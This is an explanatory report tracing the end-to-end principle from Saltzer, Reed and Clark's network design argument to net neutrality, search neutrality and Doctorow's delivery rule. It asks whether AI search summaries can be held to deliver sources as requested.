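# The end-to-end principle and AI intermediaries: should AI search and summaries deliver sources as requested?

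## What does the end-to-end principle say, and what do AI intermediaries do?

The end-to-end principle is a guideline for designing computer networks. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark named it in the early 1980s, and engineers have invoked it in design debates ever since. It began as the *end-to-end argument*, which concerns whether to build a function such as error checking inside the network or in the programs at the two ends of a connection. Over the next two decades, engineers and legal scholars drew from this design argument a rule about how intermediaries should behave. Under this *delivery rule*, an intermediary should do its best to deliver what a willing sender sends to a willing receiver, even if it would have preferred them to exchange something else.

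An *AI intermediary* is a system that stands between people and sources and uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find, rank, summarise or rewrite those sources. The most widely used is probably the AI Overview, the AI-written answer that Google shows above its ordinary search results. It had over two billion monthly users by mid-2025, according to *Answer Engines Redefine Search* in Communications of the ACM. A router forwards a web page without regard to its meaning, whereas an AI Overview replaces the page with new text. Whether the delivery rule can govern such systems depends partly on the rule's origin, because the engineering argument behind it supports less than people often suppose.

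### Careful file transfer

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, build their case on a task they call "careful file transfer". Computer A has a file on its disk, and someone wants an undamaged copy on the disk of computer B, at the other side of a network. A file transfer program runs partly on A and partly on B. The job takes five steps:

1. On A, the transfer program asks the file system to read the file from the disk, and receives it in blocks of a fixed size.
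2. Still on A, the program hands the file to the communication software, which splits it into packets.
3. The network moves the packets from A to B.
4. On B, communication software takes the data out of the packets and passes them to B's half of the transfer program.
5. B's half of the program asks the file system there to write the data to disk.

The transfer can go wrong at any of these points. In step 1, a hardware fault may cause the disk at A to return wrong data. On either computer, a software bug or a passing fault in the processor or its memory can garble data during copying. In step 3, the network may lose a packet, change some of its bits or deliver it twice. Either computer may also crash partway through, leaving an unknown amount of the work done.

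Saltzer and colleagues think it is not worthwhile to harden each step separately with duplicate copies, timeouts and recovery procedures. Protection against bugs would require correct programs, which are hard to write, and the author of the transfer program did not write all the software that the file passes through. Doing everything three times is also wasteful if failures are rare.

They propose "end-to-end check and retry" instead. A stores the file with a checksum, a short value computed from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if the file is damaged. After step 5, B's half of the program reads the new copy back from B's disk, computes its checksum and sends it to A, where the program compares it with the original. If the two match, the transfer is complete; otherwise, the program starts again from the beginning. Two or more failures on the same file probably mean that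 some part of the system needs repair. Because the check tests the finished copy, it covers every step of the transfer, and nobody has to work out which one went wrong before retrying.

Suppose the network's builders offer to guarantee reliable transmission with their own checks and retries. This would remove the threats in step 3 and leave all the others. The transfer program would still need its final checksum, and with that in place, the network's guarantee would make retries less frequent but the result no more correct. Saltzer and colleagues conclude more generally that some functions can be implemented "completely and correctly" only with the knowledge and help of the application at the end points, so the communication system cannot provide them by itself.

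Reducing retries can matter a great deal, though. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that drops one message in every hundred. If a file needs *n* messages, the chance that all of them arrive is 0.99 to the power *n*. For a hundred messages that is about 37%, and the program will need fewer than three attempts on average. For a thousand messages the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000, and sending the whole file before checking it becomes impractical. Some reliability at lower levels is therefore worthwhile. How much is a performance trade-off, and the argument does not determine whether the network or the transfer program should make the early checks.

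At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), relying on the lower-level checks alone had led to corrupted files. Several local networks were connected by gateways, computers that pass packets from one network to the next. Each hop between gateways had its own checksum, because the designers thought the main threat was corruption during transmission. Application programmers knew about the checksum and assumed that the network was reliable, but nothing protected the data while they were inside a gateway. One gateway developed an intermittent fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from input to output. A file of 50,000 bytes would therefore suffer a swap in roughly one transfer out of twenty. The source files of an operating system passed through this gateway repeatedly, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to compare them by hand with old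 listings, which Saltzer and colleagues call "the ultimate end-to-end error check".

The same reasoning applies to functions other than error correction. The ARPANET, the Internet's forerunner, returned an acknowledgement to the sender for every message it delivered. The acknowledgement was of little use to applications, because a sender wants to know whether the receiving program acted on the message, and only that program can report this. Similarly, if the network encrypts the data, users must trust it with the keys, the data are exposed after they leave the network and before they reach the application, and the application must still check that the message is authentic.

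Most programs leave reliability to TCP, the Internet's standard protocol for reliable transmission, instead of running their own checks as careful file transfer does, according to Moors in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*. TCP runs on the computers at the two ends, but it finishes its checks before the data reach the disk, so it gives no protection against errors in writing to the disk. Programmers accept this because an application-level check is a burden to write and run, and because errors inside a single computer are rare enough to ignore. Moors concludes that the deciding factor is trust, because a programmer can judge the reliability of the local machine much more easily than that of unknown machines along the way. He also objects to the word "completely", because a corrupted file can happen to produce the right checksum, so even a check at the ends gives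 only a high probability that the file is intact.

### Finding the ends

Whether a function belongs in the network depends on what the communication is for. Saltzer and colleagues illustrate this with a live telephone call over a packet network, where the listener needs sound at a steady rate. If the network holds back later packets while it replaces a damaged one, the speech will stutter. It is better to play the damaged packet, or to fill the gap with silence, noise or a repeat of the previous packet. If the listener misses something, they can explain that "someone dropped a glass" and ask the speaker to say it again.

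If the same speech is instead recorded as a message for the recipient to play later, a short delay on the way to storage does no harm. Accuracy matters more than in a live conversation, because the listener cannot ask a recording to repeat a sentence. There is no objection to reliability measures in the network in this case, and some reason to want them. The advice is therefore the opposite of that for live conversation, even though the data are of the same kind. Saltzer and colleagues conclude that the end-to-end argument is "not an absolute rule" but a guideline, and that applying it requires care in identifying the ends.

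In the telephone call, the ends are the two people and the telephones are equipment, which is easy to see when each person is holding the device. Clark and Blumenthal, in *The end-to-end argument and application design*, give a harder case. A person in St. Louis wants to move a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. She has both computers send her a checksum of the file, and she compares the two. The computers in San Francisco and Boston are the ends of the data's path, but the only person who wants the transfer is in St. Louis, and to her both computers are agents she has decided to trust. If one of them corrupted the file on purpose and reported the checksum of the correct version, her comparison would not reveal it.

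In this report, an *endpoint* is therefore a party whose purposes the communication serves. The endpoints for a web article are usually its author and reader. The machines that store, carry or display the article are not endpoints in this sense, however close they are to the reader.

### From a design argument to a rule of conduct

The 1984 paper by Saltzer and colleagues does not require networks to be neutral. Nothing in its careful file transfer example forbids an Internet provider from discarding every packet of a rival's video service. The final check would show that the file had not arrived, and every retry would fail in the same way. Saltzer and colleagues had in mind a network that makes mistakes but has no interest in the outcome, and two ends that both want the transfer to succeed. Their argument is about where a designer has to put a check. It gives users no claim against the network's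 owner, and it allows the network to add features to improve performance.

The duty came later, partly from the same people. In 1996, during the US dispute that the Communications Decency Act provoked over indecent material online, Reed wrote to the Interesting People mailing list as a co-author of the end-to-end paper. He asked for help in discouraging changes to the Internet's routing architecture that served political goals. He thought such controls belonged in agreements and protocols between the end users. This was still a claim about where to put a function, but the function was now censorship, and the reason for keeping it out of the routers was no longer that it would work badly there.

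Two years later, Reed, Saltzer and Clark restated the argument more broadly in *Active Networking and End-To-End Arguments*. They wrote that the lower layers of a network should provide only resources that are useful across many applications, and that each application should be free to organise those resources for its own ends. They called these goals "network transparency" and "application autonomy". Their main reason was that nobody can foresee the best uses of a network. They argued that the experiments that led to the World Wide Web would never have happened if the Internet's designers had optimised it for telephone-style connections. But they advised readers to take each design case by case, and mentioned exceptions such as the Kerberos login system, which handled protection against replayed messages itself instead of leaving it to application programmers, because few of them had understood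 how to do it correctly.

The legal scholar Barbara van Schewick has argued that these are two different principles with the same name. According to the *Overview* of her book *Internet Architecture and Innovation*, the early paper has a "narrow version" and the later papers a "broad version", and the authors never pointed out the change. This causes a good deal of confusion, since engineers on opposite sides of a question can both cite the end-to-end arguments. Neither version requires a network with no features. In an op-ed posted by Stanford Law School, van Schewick writes that the arguments allow some forms of priority treatment for traffic and do not require the network to be "stupid".

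Saltzer, who co-wrote the original paper, came very close to the delivery rule in *"Open Access" is Just the Tip of the Iceberg* (1999), which accused cable companies of acting as gatekeepers to the Internet. Some limited how long a customer could watch streaming video, which would one day compete with cable television. Others forbade customers to run a web site from home while selling web hosting themselves. In each case, the provider had a technical excuse for a restriction that also served its financial interest. Saltzer now summed up the end-to-end argument as "don't force any service, feature, or restriction on the customer". The essay is about who gets to decide, not about transmission errors, so its criticism applies even if the company's equipment works perfectly.

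Wu (2003), in *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination*, quoted that sentence of Saltzer's when he argued for a law against discrimination by broadband providers. His footnote credits it to the 1984 paper, a small slip that shows how completely the two ideas had merged. Wu's own argument is about innovation. He treats the Internet as a platform on which applications compete for users, and argues that the best ones win only if the platform's owner does not favour any. He also wrote that neutrality "depends entirely on what set of subjects you choose to be neutral among", a difficulty that will matter for any intermediary that has to choose. The Internet's basic protocol looked neutral because it treated all data applications alike, but in practice it favoured email over voice and video, which, unlike email, cannot wait a few milliseconds.

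Others doubted that the principle could justify so much. Clark and Blumenthal (2000, final version 2001), in *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, observed that the early examples assumed both ends were willing to cooperate. Spam had already broken that assumption, because the receiver does not want the message. Third parties such as employers and governments had also begun to insert themselves between people who did want to communicate. Clark and Blumenthal wrote that the end-to-end arguments offer no obvious framework for this situation. Most people in a free society will side with the ends if these are "dissidents" and the third party is a repressive government. Many are less sure if the ends are called "terrorists" instead, even though the technical facts are the same.

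In 2004 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the Internet's technical design, reviewed the principle in a memo, RFC 3724, titled *The Rise of the Middle and the Future of End-to-End*. The memo's editors, Kempf and Austein (2004), describe how the principle began as a question of where best not to put functions and came to stand for openness, user choice and the easy introduction of new services. They note that these concerns were not part of the original principle, but consider them to have become at least as important as the principle itself. They do not want to ban services from the middle of the network, and say a service there can respect the principle if it operates with the "explicit knowledge and involvement of endpoints" wherever it depends on them to work properly. That condition is stricter than it looks, because many services work without either end knowing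 what they do.

In a later paper, Clark and Blumenthal proposed replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust". Email had always passed through servers in the middle without end-to-end confirmation, and it worked because people built those servers to be very reliable. When a volunteer in Africa had to use a mail server that kept losing messages, she numbered her emails in the subject line and her correspondents acknowledged the numbers, which restored the end-to-end check by hand. Clark and Blumenthal conclude that a function belongs wherever the endpoints can trust someone to perform it. A server that a user has freely chosen and trusts then counts as part of that user's own end. A server that the user cannot avoid may also be trustworthy, but the fact that people use it is no assurance that it is. The parties may also disagree about where an end stops and the middle begins, since "sometimes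 one actor's end is another actor's middle".

An AI search tool fits this description well. A reader may see it as an assistant at the reader's end, while an article's author sees it as a third party in the middle. By this stage, the argument had moved from wires and routers to services that handle content, and extending it to search engines and social media feeds raises problems that networks never had.

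### How an AI search answer comes about

A traditional search engine returns "a ranked list" of links, according to *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025) by Ofcom, the British communications regulator. The engine chooses and orders the pages, but a reader who follows a link gets the page from its publisher, meaning anyone who puts content on the web. AI search tools write an answer instead. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025) divides these tools into chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and summaries on the results pages of ordinary search engines, such as AI Overviews.

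Both kinds typically depend on retrieval-augmented generation. The system first looks up documents relevant to the question, then adds text from them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. According to an ima.press summary of Ofcom's paper, programs still crawl the web and build an index of it, and the language model is used after the lookup.

The system can *relay* a source to the reader unchanged, *select* among sources or parts of them, *rewrite* a source in other words, or *generate* new text. The table shows where each happens. Details vary between products, and some systems search again after reading the first results.

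| Step | What the system does | Kind of handling |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the query | Turns the person's question into one or more searches | Rewriting, of the reader's words |
| Retrieving | Finds candidate pages in an index, or fetches them from the web | Selection |
| Ranking | Puts the candidates in order and drops the lowest | Selection |
| Choosing passages | Places parts of the remaining pages in the model's input | Selection, within a source |
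| Writing | Composes an answer from the passages and from what the model learned in training | Rewriting and generation |
| Citing | Attaches links to some of the sources | Selection; the link itself relays an address |
| Displaying | Arranges the answer, links and any quotations on the screen | Selection; relay of exact quotations |

Search already involved selection and relay, but the first and fifth steps are new. In a file transfer, the network carries the request and the file without changing their contents. An AI intermediary may change both the reader's question on its way out and the author's text on its way back.

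In the fifth step, rewriting and generation are hard to tell apart. The model rewrites a source when it restates one sentence from one page, but it generates text that no author sent when it compares two pages, draws a conclusion that neither contains, or fills a gap with something from its training. An ordinary paragraph of an AI answer may contain both kinds of text, with nothing on the screen to show which is which.

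Suppose someone asks such a system whether, according to Saltzer and colleagues, a network should correct errors in voice traffic. The system searches for the end-to-end argument and voice packets, finds the 1984 paper and ranks it first. It then places the passage about a live telephone call in the model's input. The model writes that the network should not correct the errors, because the delay would do more harm than the errors themselves, and cites the paper. The answer agrees with the passage, and the citation leads to the right document. But the answer misreports the paper, because the system left out the next paragraph, which reaches the opposite conclusion for recorded messages.

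This failure resembles the one at the MIT gateway. The paper reaches the operator, the company that runs the system, with every byte intact, and so does the answer when it reaches the reader. The loss occurs between those two transfers, where no network check applies. A final checksum would not help either, because it tests whether two files are identical, and an answer is supposed to differ from its sources. A check on AI answers has to compare meanings.

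The remaining remedy is for readers to click on the citation and read the original, just as the MIT programmers went back to the old listings. But a Pew Research Center study, reported in Communications of the ACM, found that just 1% of Google users who came across an AI Overview clicked on a link inside it.

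## Can a rule for networks apply to search engines and feeds?

In *End to End* (2023), the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow proposes extending the delivery rule to search engines, social media feeds and email. Someone who dials Tony's Pizza, he reasons, expects to reach it even if Domino's would pay the phone company to take the call. He argues that technology between a willing speaker and a willing listener should similarly make "a best effort to deliver the speaker's message". He calls this the end-to-end principle and regards net neutrality as another name for it. The 1984 paper contains no such duty, so the proposal needs its own justification.

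### Feeds, search results and spam folders

On social media, the rule would mean that people see what the accounts they follow publish. Doctorow complains that Facebook, Twitter, TikTok and YouTube treat the list of accounts a user follows as suggestions, not commands. The platforms use the list to work out what else to recommend. They then charge performers, news outlets and political groups for "boosting" posts to people who have already asked for them.

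Under the *exact-match rule*, a search for a specific, identifiable item must return that item first. If someone types a product's name or number into Amazon, that product should come ahead of Amazon's own-brand copy and any rival product whose seller paid for the top position. A search for an album on Spotify should bring up the album, not a playlist of soundalikes with the same name. Doctorow thinks the way Amazon currently ranks results is already illegal in the United States, as an unfair and deceptive practice under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act.

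He wants email users to be able to overrule the spam filter permanently, so that once a subscriber marks a newsletter as not spam, Gmail never puts it in the spam folder again.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that Doctorow advises, has published a very similar proposal. It says an exact match on a search engine could be a verified listing for a local business, a single document with the exact title, or a website whose name matches the search term. These should appear above ads for lookalike businesses, some of which are scams. Email services would automatically treat everyone in a user's address book as a trusted sender. The EFF leaves open how the rule would take effect. Legislators could write it into law, regulators could make it part of a settlement, funders could insist on it, or platforms could adopt it voluntarily.

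### The case for the rule

Both proposals rely heavily on the claim that breaches are easy to detect. If someone searches for "Yelp reviews of Tony's Pizzeria", anyone can see whether the Yelp page comes first. It is harder to tell whether Google is being unfair when someone searches for a restaurant and Google shows its own reviews above Yelp's. That depends partly on whether Google sincerely thinks its reviews are more useful, which Doctorow calls "an almost metaphysical question". Regulators cannot count on finding evidence like the internal email chain in Yelp's case, in which an engineer complained about an order to put Yelp's reviews below Google's even though Yelp's were better.

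The EFF contrasts an end-to-end rule with a rule against harassment. To enforce a harassment rule, a regulator would have to define harassment, decide whether a given act qualifies, and decide whether the platform did enough about it. People could argue in good faith about these questions for years. To test whether a feed follows an end-to-end rule, a regulator can publish a few posts and check whether they reach the account's followers.

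The rule is also cheap to follow. Expensive rules protect the companies that can afford them. If copyright filters were compulsory, for example, the EFF says a new service without $100 million to build one would have to rent one from a large competitor or stay out of the market. Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers, already shows people the posts of the accounts they follow, so a church group or car club with its own server would only have to leave that feature in place.

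Doctorow does not want to ban recommendations. He calls a ranked feed or a feed of suggestions "a great option", provided that users can also get a plain feed of what they asked for. Without the plain feed as a baseline, a company can fill the recommended feed with advertising and users have nothing to compare it with. This argument is attractive because nobody has to define a good recommendation, since each user can look at both feeds and decide.

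The proposals have limits that their authors accept. The rule needs a willing recipient, so it protects politicians' fundraising emails only when the recipient signed up for them. The EFF would let email services add warnings to messages with malicious links or attachments, as long as the messages are still delivered. Doctorow concedes that people will argue about typing errors and products that share a name, but expects these arguments to be easier to settle than arguments about which suggestions are good. He also thinks the internet probably needs other rules.

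The email rule also depends on verifying who sent a message, a problem Doctorow notes in his column that engineers are still working on. He praises RFC 822, the 1982 standard for email messages, for leaving that problem aside. But if an email service guaranteed delivery for trusted senders, a fraudster who forged the address of someone in the user's address book would also reach the inbox, perhaps with a warning attached. The service would therefore have to judge whether a message really came from the trusted sender before applying the rule, which is harder than looking up a name on a list.

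### The right to leave

The EFF pairs the delivery rule with a "right of exit". Many people stay on platforms they dislike because their friends are there and they cannot all agree where to go. Performers stay because their audiences would lose the media they have bought. On Mastodon, a user who falls out with a server's operator can export the lists of accounts they follow and accounts that follow them, load them onto another server, and carry on. For films or music with digital locks, the EFF suggests that the old platform should have to pass messages between creators and their customers. A creator who moved to a rival could then send earlier buyers a code to download the work again.

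The two principles are meant to work together. The delivery rule restricts what a platform may do to the people who stay, and the right of exit gives the platform a reason to treat them well. In search, though, leaving already looks easy, since users have no list of friends to move. During the US antitrust investigation of Google in 2012, its spokespeople repeatedly said that "competition is just a click away".

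The legal scholar Frank Pasquale thought this irrelevant. In *Paradoxes of Digital Antitrust* (2013), he observed that the complaints had come from businesses that wanted people to find them, and these businesses had to be wherever the searchers were. A website gains nothing from being free to use Bing if its customers use Google. Searchers may never learn that a search engine has hidden something from them, and so have no reason to switch.

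### The search neutrality dispute

The argument over what search engines owe to websites predates Doctorow's proposal. It began with Foundem, a small British price-comparison site that Adam and Shivaun Raff founded in 2005. According to Phillips-Brown's *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023), Google changed its algorithm on 26 June 2006 and Foundem fell from the top three results to somewhere in the 70s, while Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top. The Raffs began a campaign for "search neutrality", the idea that a search engine should rank pages on relevance alone.

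Pasquale gave the campaign a legal argument. In *Internet Nondiscrimination Principles for Competition Policy Online* (2008), his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, he pointed out that search engines were demanding net neutrality from cable and telephone companies, and argued that a similar obligation should apply to search engines. He wanted them to disclose how their business relationships affected rankings, and he wanted a government body with the power to inspect their algorithms. He and Oren Bracha had already made the case for such a body in *Federal Search Commission?* (2008).

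Some supporters of net neutrality refused to extend it to search engines. Pasquale suggested that one of them, the lawyer Marvin Ammori, was inconsistent. Ammori (2012) answered in *“Search Neutrality” and Network Neutrality* that the two were very different, and that this was why far fewer advocates supported search neutrality.

James Grimmelmann, also a legal scholar, became the leading sceptic. His *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010) found eight meanings that advocates had given the term and argued that none of them would lead to sensible regulation. One was equality, which would forbid a search engine to differentiate between websites at all. Grimmelmann objected that people use search engines because they differentiate, and that favouring some kinds of content "isn't a defect for a search engine—it's the point" (quoted in Goldman's *Grimmelmann on “Search Neutrality”*, 2011).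 Another meaning was objectivity, which assumes that results are either correct or incorrect. He replied that search always involves guessing the "diverse and unknown intentions of users", so there is no fact for a regulator to check. On this view, Yahoo, which ranked Foundem highly, and Google had different opinions of the site.

The comparison with networks fails here because a search query may not specify a destination. A router forwards a packet using the address the sender put on it, but when a person searches for "air purifier", the search engine has to infer which pages they want.

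A weaker demand is that a search engine should not "manipulate" its results. In a 2012 blog post, *Some Thoughts on Antitrust, Neutrality, and Universal Search*, Grimmelmann argued that manipulation is a departure from some baseline, and that nobody had said what the baseline was. Requiring engineers to change the algorithm without knowing which sites would gain or lose would have prevented at least one useful fix. An unscrupulous seller of glasses had deliberately provoked furious reviews because the attention raised his site's ranking, and Google stopped him with a change aimed at sites like his. Banning only the changes that help Google at its competitors' expense could also block changes that help users. When Google put its own maps among the results, it hurt rival map services but saved users a click.

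Phillips-Brown, a philosopher, has since made the sceptical argument more precise. He imagines two pages that a search for "hurricane" might return. The first explains in detail how hurricanes form and also covers forest fires and an obscure storm. The second explains hurricane formation only briefly, but covers tornadoes and Hurricane Katrina. The first page is more informative about hurricanes in general, while the second covers a more popular storm and a disaster more similar to hurricanes. Informativeness, popularity and similarity are all dimensions of relevance, but the idea of relevance doesn't determine how much weight each should get. To rank one page above the other, a search engine must use some other value to set the weights, which makes ranking by relevance alone impossible.

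Phillips-Brown grants that the searcher's purpose sometimes fixes the weights, but a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no purpose definite enough to settle the order. Choosing at random doesn't help either. Suppose a newspaper will interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws one of the six names, each candidate has the same chance, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it draws a party first and then a candidate from that party, the parties have the same chance, but each Democrat has twice the chance of each Republican.

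Complaints of bias can still be valid. Phillips-Brown distinguishes between values that *complement* relevance, by deciding the order of pages where relevance doesn't, and values that *override* it, by putting a less relevant page above a more relevant one. Some complementing is inevitable, but overriding is avoidable. The European Commission accused Google of overriding when it fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service over rivals such as Foundem. The US Federal Trade Commission had dropped most of its own search-bias case in January 2013, concluding that Google's changes had mainly improved its results.

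Grimmelmann later took a similar view in *Speech Engines* (2014), which describes a search engine as an adviser to its users rather than a conduit for websites or an editor with its own opinions. On this view, users cannot demand the "correct" ranking, but they can demand loyalty, and they can legitimately complain if the search engine deliberately misleads them about what it considers relevant.

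Pasquale argues that users cannot tell when someone has broken any such standard. He calls search a "credence good", a product whose quality buyers find hard to judge even after using it. If Google gave every YouTube video a higher authority score after buying YouTube, the videos would appear at the top, and users would have no way of knowing whether they deserved to. The sceptics have the stronger argument about definitions, since no one has produced a neutral ranking for "hurricane". But their preferred alternative, honesty, is very hard to verify from outside.

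### Searches without an exact match

The exact-match rule avoids most of this dispute because it applies only where nobody has to weigh one kind of relevance against another. Even the sceptics accept that such searches exist. Grimmelmann accepts that a few queries, such as "4263 feet in meters", have an objectively correct result. He also remarks that when people search for a product by name, hundreds of near-identical comparison sites insert themselves into a transaction that hardly needs them. Phillips-Brown grants that some purposes fully determine the ranking. Pasquale describes "navigational" searches, in which someone is looking for a particular website they already know. The rule does not depend on the search engine's honesty, because anyone can see whether the named item came first.

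However, the rule doesn't resolve the cases that started the dispute. It would entitle someone who typed "Foundem" into Google to Foundem's website, but a comparison site needs customers who type "digital camera" and have never heard of it. Similarly, Doctorow's rule settles the search for "Yelp reviews of Tony's Pizzeria", but he deliberately sets aside the search for a restaurant, which Yelp and Google were fighting over.

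Product reviews are another such case. Doctorow writes on his blog, Pluralistic (2025), that Housefresh, a small site that tests air purifiers thoroughly, loses out in Google's results to content farms that publish poor summaries of Amazon reviews in hidden sections of once-reputable sites such as Forbes.com. People with bad allergies or weak immune systems depend on these machines, so poor recommendations can harm them. But a person who searches for the best air purifier has not named Housefresh, so Google can rank it low without breaking the exact-match rule, which also covers only the first result.

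Open-ended searches also matter because a search engine has most influence when the person has asked for nothing in particular, and the exact-match rule does not apply to such searches. Pasquale's example was the query "net neutrality". In October 2006, and again in April 2008, the great majority of Google's unpaid results for it came from organisations in favour of the policy. This may have reflected opinion on the web, Google's own support for net neutrality, or a habit of ranking university sites highly. Many of the people searching had no settled view, and the results would help them form one.

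It isn't always clear which searches the rule covers. *Algorithmic neutrality* is both the title of Phillips-Brown's paper and its subject. Someone who types those two words may want the paper, or may want an introduction to the topic and not know the paper exists. Under the EFF's wording, the paper should come first if it is the document "you're seeking", but the search engine has to guess whether it is. Websites can also choose names to exploit the rule. If a website can claim the top position because its name matches the search term, a content farm can call itself Best Air Purifier. To stop this, the search engine would have to decide whether the person meant the website or the product, but the rule was supposed to make such guesses about intentions unnecessary.

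The principle fits feeds better than search engines. When people follow an account, they name a sender and make a standing request, as they would by subscribing to a newspaper, so the platform does not have to infer what they want. It still has to order the posts, usually by showing the newest first, which treats all posts alike but gives more space to accounts that post constantly. This seems a small problem compared with those of search, because users can see the order, understand it, and unfollow anyone who posts too much.

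### Doctorow on AI summaries

In May 2026 Google announced what it called the largest changes to its search engine in over 25 years. Silva (2026) writes in *Google’s ‘New Era for AI Search’ May Threaten Democracy* that the company was moving from AI Overviews towards AI Mode, a fully conversational interface. The following month Doctorow published *Gemini is better than search because Google enshittified search* on his blog. Gemini is Google's AI model, and "enshittification" is his word for how platforms get worse once they have locked in their users.

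Doctorow begins by saying people keep confessing to him that they now read only the AI summary and no longer click on the links, even to check it. They know the summaries contain errors, but find them right often enough. He does not think they are foolish, because web pages bury useful information under pop-ups and padding, such as the 2,500 words of reminiscence above an omelette recipe, and a summary lets readers skip all that.

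He mostly blames Google for the state of those pages, for three reasons. When its search revenue stopped growing, Google deliberately made search worse, because people who have to search two or three times see two or three times as many advertisements. Google and Facebook also rigged the display advertising market and now take 51% of the revenue. Publishers who earned less per advertisement put more of them on each page, which drove readers away and led to still more advertisements. Google also ranked cheap spam above careful work, which made careful work harder to sustain. The summaries therefore solve a problem Google created, and do so by taking the remaining value from the sites they summarise without sending them readers.

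Doctorow explains in detail why pages got worse, but his evidence that this is why people prefer summaries consists of what his acquaintances tell him. His best support is Kagi, a search engine that costs $10 a month. He says Kagi rents Google's index, ranks the pages with its own algorithm, and produces far better results, so Google could do the same if it chose to. This is suggestive, but spammers have much less reason to study a small paid service's ranking than Google's.

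Others describe ordinary search as less broken. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie writes in *The Future of Search* (2025) that even for an obscure query, one of Google's links will quite likely lead to what you want, once you scroll past the clutter. In Talking Points Memo's *Google, AI, Oligarchy and the End of the ‘Open Web’*, another critic of the company admits to relying on its AI answers because they are quick and often useful for simple, concrete questions. That convenience would attract readers even if every web page were excellent. Both explanations may be true, but better pages and better rankings should bring many readers back to the links if Doctorow is right, and fewer if convenience is the main cause.

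Doctorow does not apply the delivery rule to summaries. His essay never mentions the end-to-end principle. He objects that Google has broken a bargain in which publishers supplied pages and Google supplied visitors. He even praises the early Google as a conduit that "neutrally adjudicated the relevance of every web page". Grimmelmann and Phillips-Brown reject the idea that relevance can be judged neutrally, and Doctorow's own 2023 proposal did not rely on it.

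The 2023 rule would still cover some AI Overviews. Under the EFF's wording, the article should appear at the top of the screen, so a person who types its exact title and gets a summary above the link would have grounds to complain. But most of the people in Doctorow's essay asked for information without naming a page and were willing to receive the summary.

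## What has a person asked for when they ask an AI?

Following an account or dialing a phone number is a request specific enough for an intermediary to carry out. But people who ask an AI system a question often don't name a sender or a message, so it is unclear what the end-to-end principle would require the system to deliver. How serious this problem is depends on the request.

### Requests about one guideline

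Suppose a national health agency publishes a guideline on treating sinus infections with an antibiotic. One paragraph gives the dose for adults, and a footnote lowers it for people with kidney disease.

A reader might first give an AI system the guideline's address and ask it to open the page. This request settles almost everything, because the agency supplies the text and the system only has to relay it. The reader probably hasn't said whether a copy stored last year will do, so the system decides that. Apart from that, whether the system delivered the page as requested is a yes-or-no question, which anyone can answer by comparing the page on the screen with the one on the agency's site.

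If the reader asks for a quotation of the paragraph on dosage, the request fixes the source and the wording, but the system decides where the quotation stops. If it leaves off the footnote, it can copy every word correctly and still omit information that a reader with kidney disease needs. A computer can check the wording by searching the guideline for the quoted string. A human reader has to judge whether the cut was a good one, which usually doesn't take long.

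When someone asks an AI to translate a medical guideline, the system chooses the words, but every sentence of the original should have a counterpart. A summary has to leave most of the guideline out, and people who ask for one rarely say what to keep, so the system decides whether to include a footnote and whether to write for a doctor or a patient. A checker can prove that a translation or summary has failed, for instance by finding a wrong dose, but nobody can prove that a summary is the one the reader asked for, since many different summaries would satisfy the same request.

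Next, the reader asks for sources on this treatment, which specifies a topic but no particular source. The guideline would be a reasonable result, but so would a clinical trial or a forum where patients describe side effects. The operator's index limits what the system can find, and the operator's ranking and model determine what the reader sees. A page about a different drug would clearly fail, but there is no yes-or-no test for which pages on the right drug to show, for the same reason that there is no neutral ranking for "hurricane".

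Finally, the reader asks, "Should I take this drug?" This specifies a decision but leaves out nearly everything that bears on it, such as how bad the infection is, what other medicines the reader takes and how much they mind side effects. Only the reader knows some of these things, so the system has to ask, make assumptions or answer in general terms. The operator may also have instructed it to refer such questions to a doctor. A doctor could judge whether the answer is good advice, but nobody could judge whether the system delivered a message intact, because nobody sent the reader a message about their own case.

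Some requests are for a specific item even though they don't name it. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) discusses "tip of the tongue" requests, in which someone has come across an item before but cannot recall its name. A request for "the guideline my doctor showed me, with the flow chart" has one right answer, but only the person who asked can recognise it, so a regulator could not run the test on their behalf.

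### What people ask for

Most people who use AI search seem to want more than a lookup. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 24,069 conversations collected in the spring of 2025 on a site where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI search systems and can vote for the better answer. Only 19.3% of the prompts were factual lookups. The rest were requests for things such as analysis, recommendations and explanations. Some visitors may have come to test the systems, so their questions could be harder than usual.

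A larger study, *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The researchers labelled 3,077 questions by hand, trained classifiers on them, and used the classifiers to sort more than 1.8 million prompts that people had written to chatbots. About 40% of the prompts were information-seeking, and about 60% of those were "analytical", meaning that the answer required interpretation, comparison or advice. But the study counts summarising and translating as content creation rather than information-seeking, so the 60% leaves out people who give a chatbot a document and ask for a summary. These people are the most likely to have a particular source in mind.

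Their labels also show how hard it is to tell the kinds of request apart. They class the question "If I am allergic to azithromycin, can I take amoxicillin?" as "factoid", meaning that a single verifiable source can answer it. A reference work can supply the general answer, but the person may treat that answer as permission, and the system does not know whether they are also allergic to penicillin, the family of drugs that includes amoxicillin.

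The closest thing to a measure of how often people name a source comes from academic search. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket et al., 2026) compares queries to Asta, an AI research assistant, with queries to Semantic Scholar, a traditional search engine for papers. Requests for a specific paper made up a larger share of queries on Semantic Scholar. Queries there averaged about 5 words, against 17 for Asta's paper finder and 37 for its question-answering tool, where some people pasted in paragraphs from their own drafts. Keywords were still the most common query style on Asta, even among experienced users.

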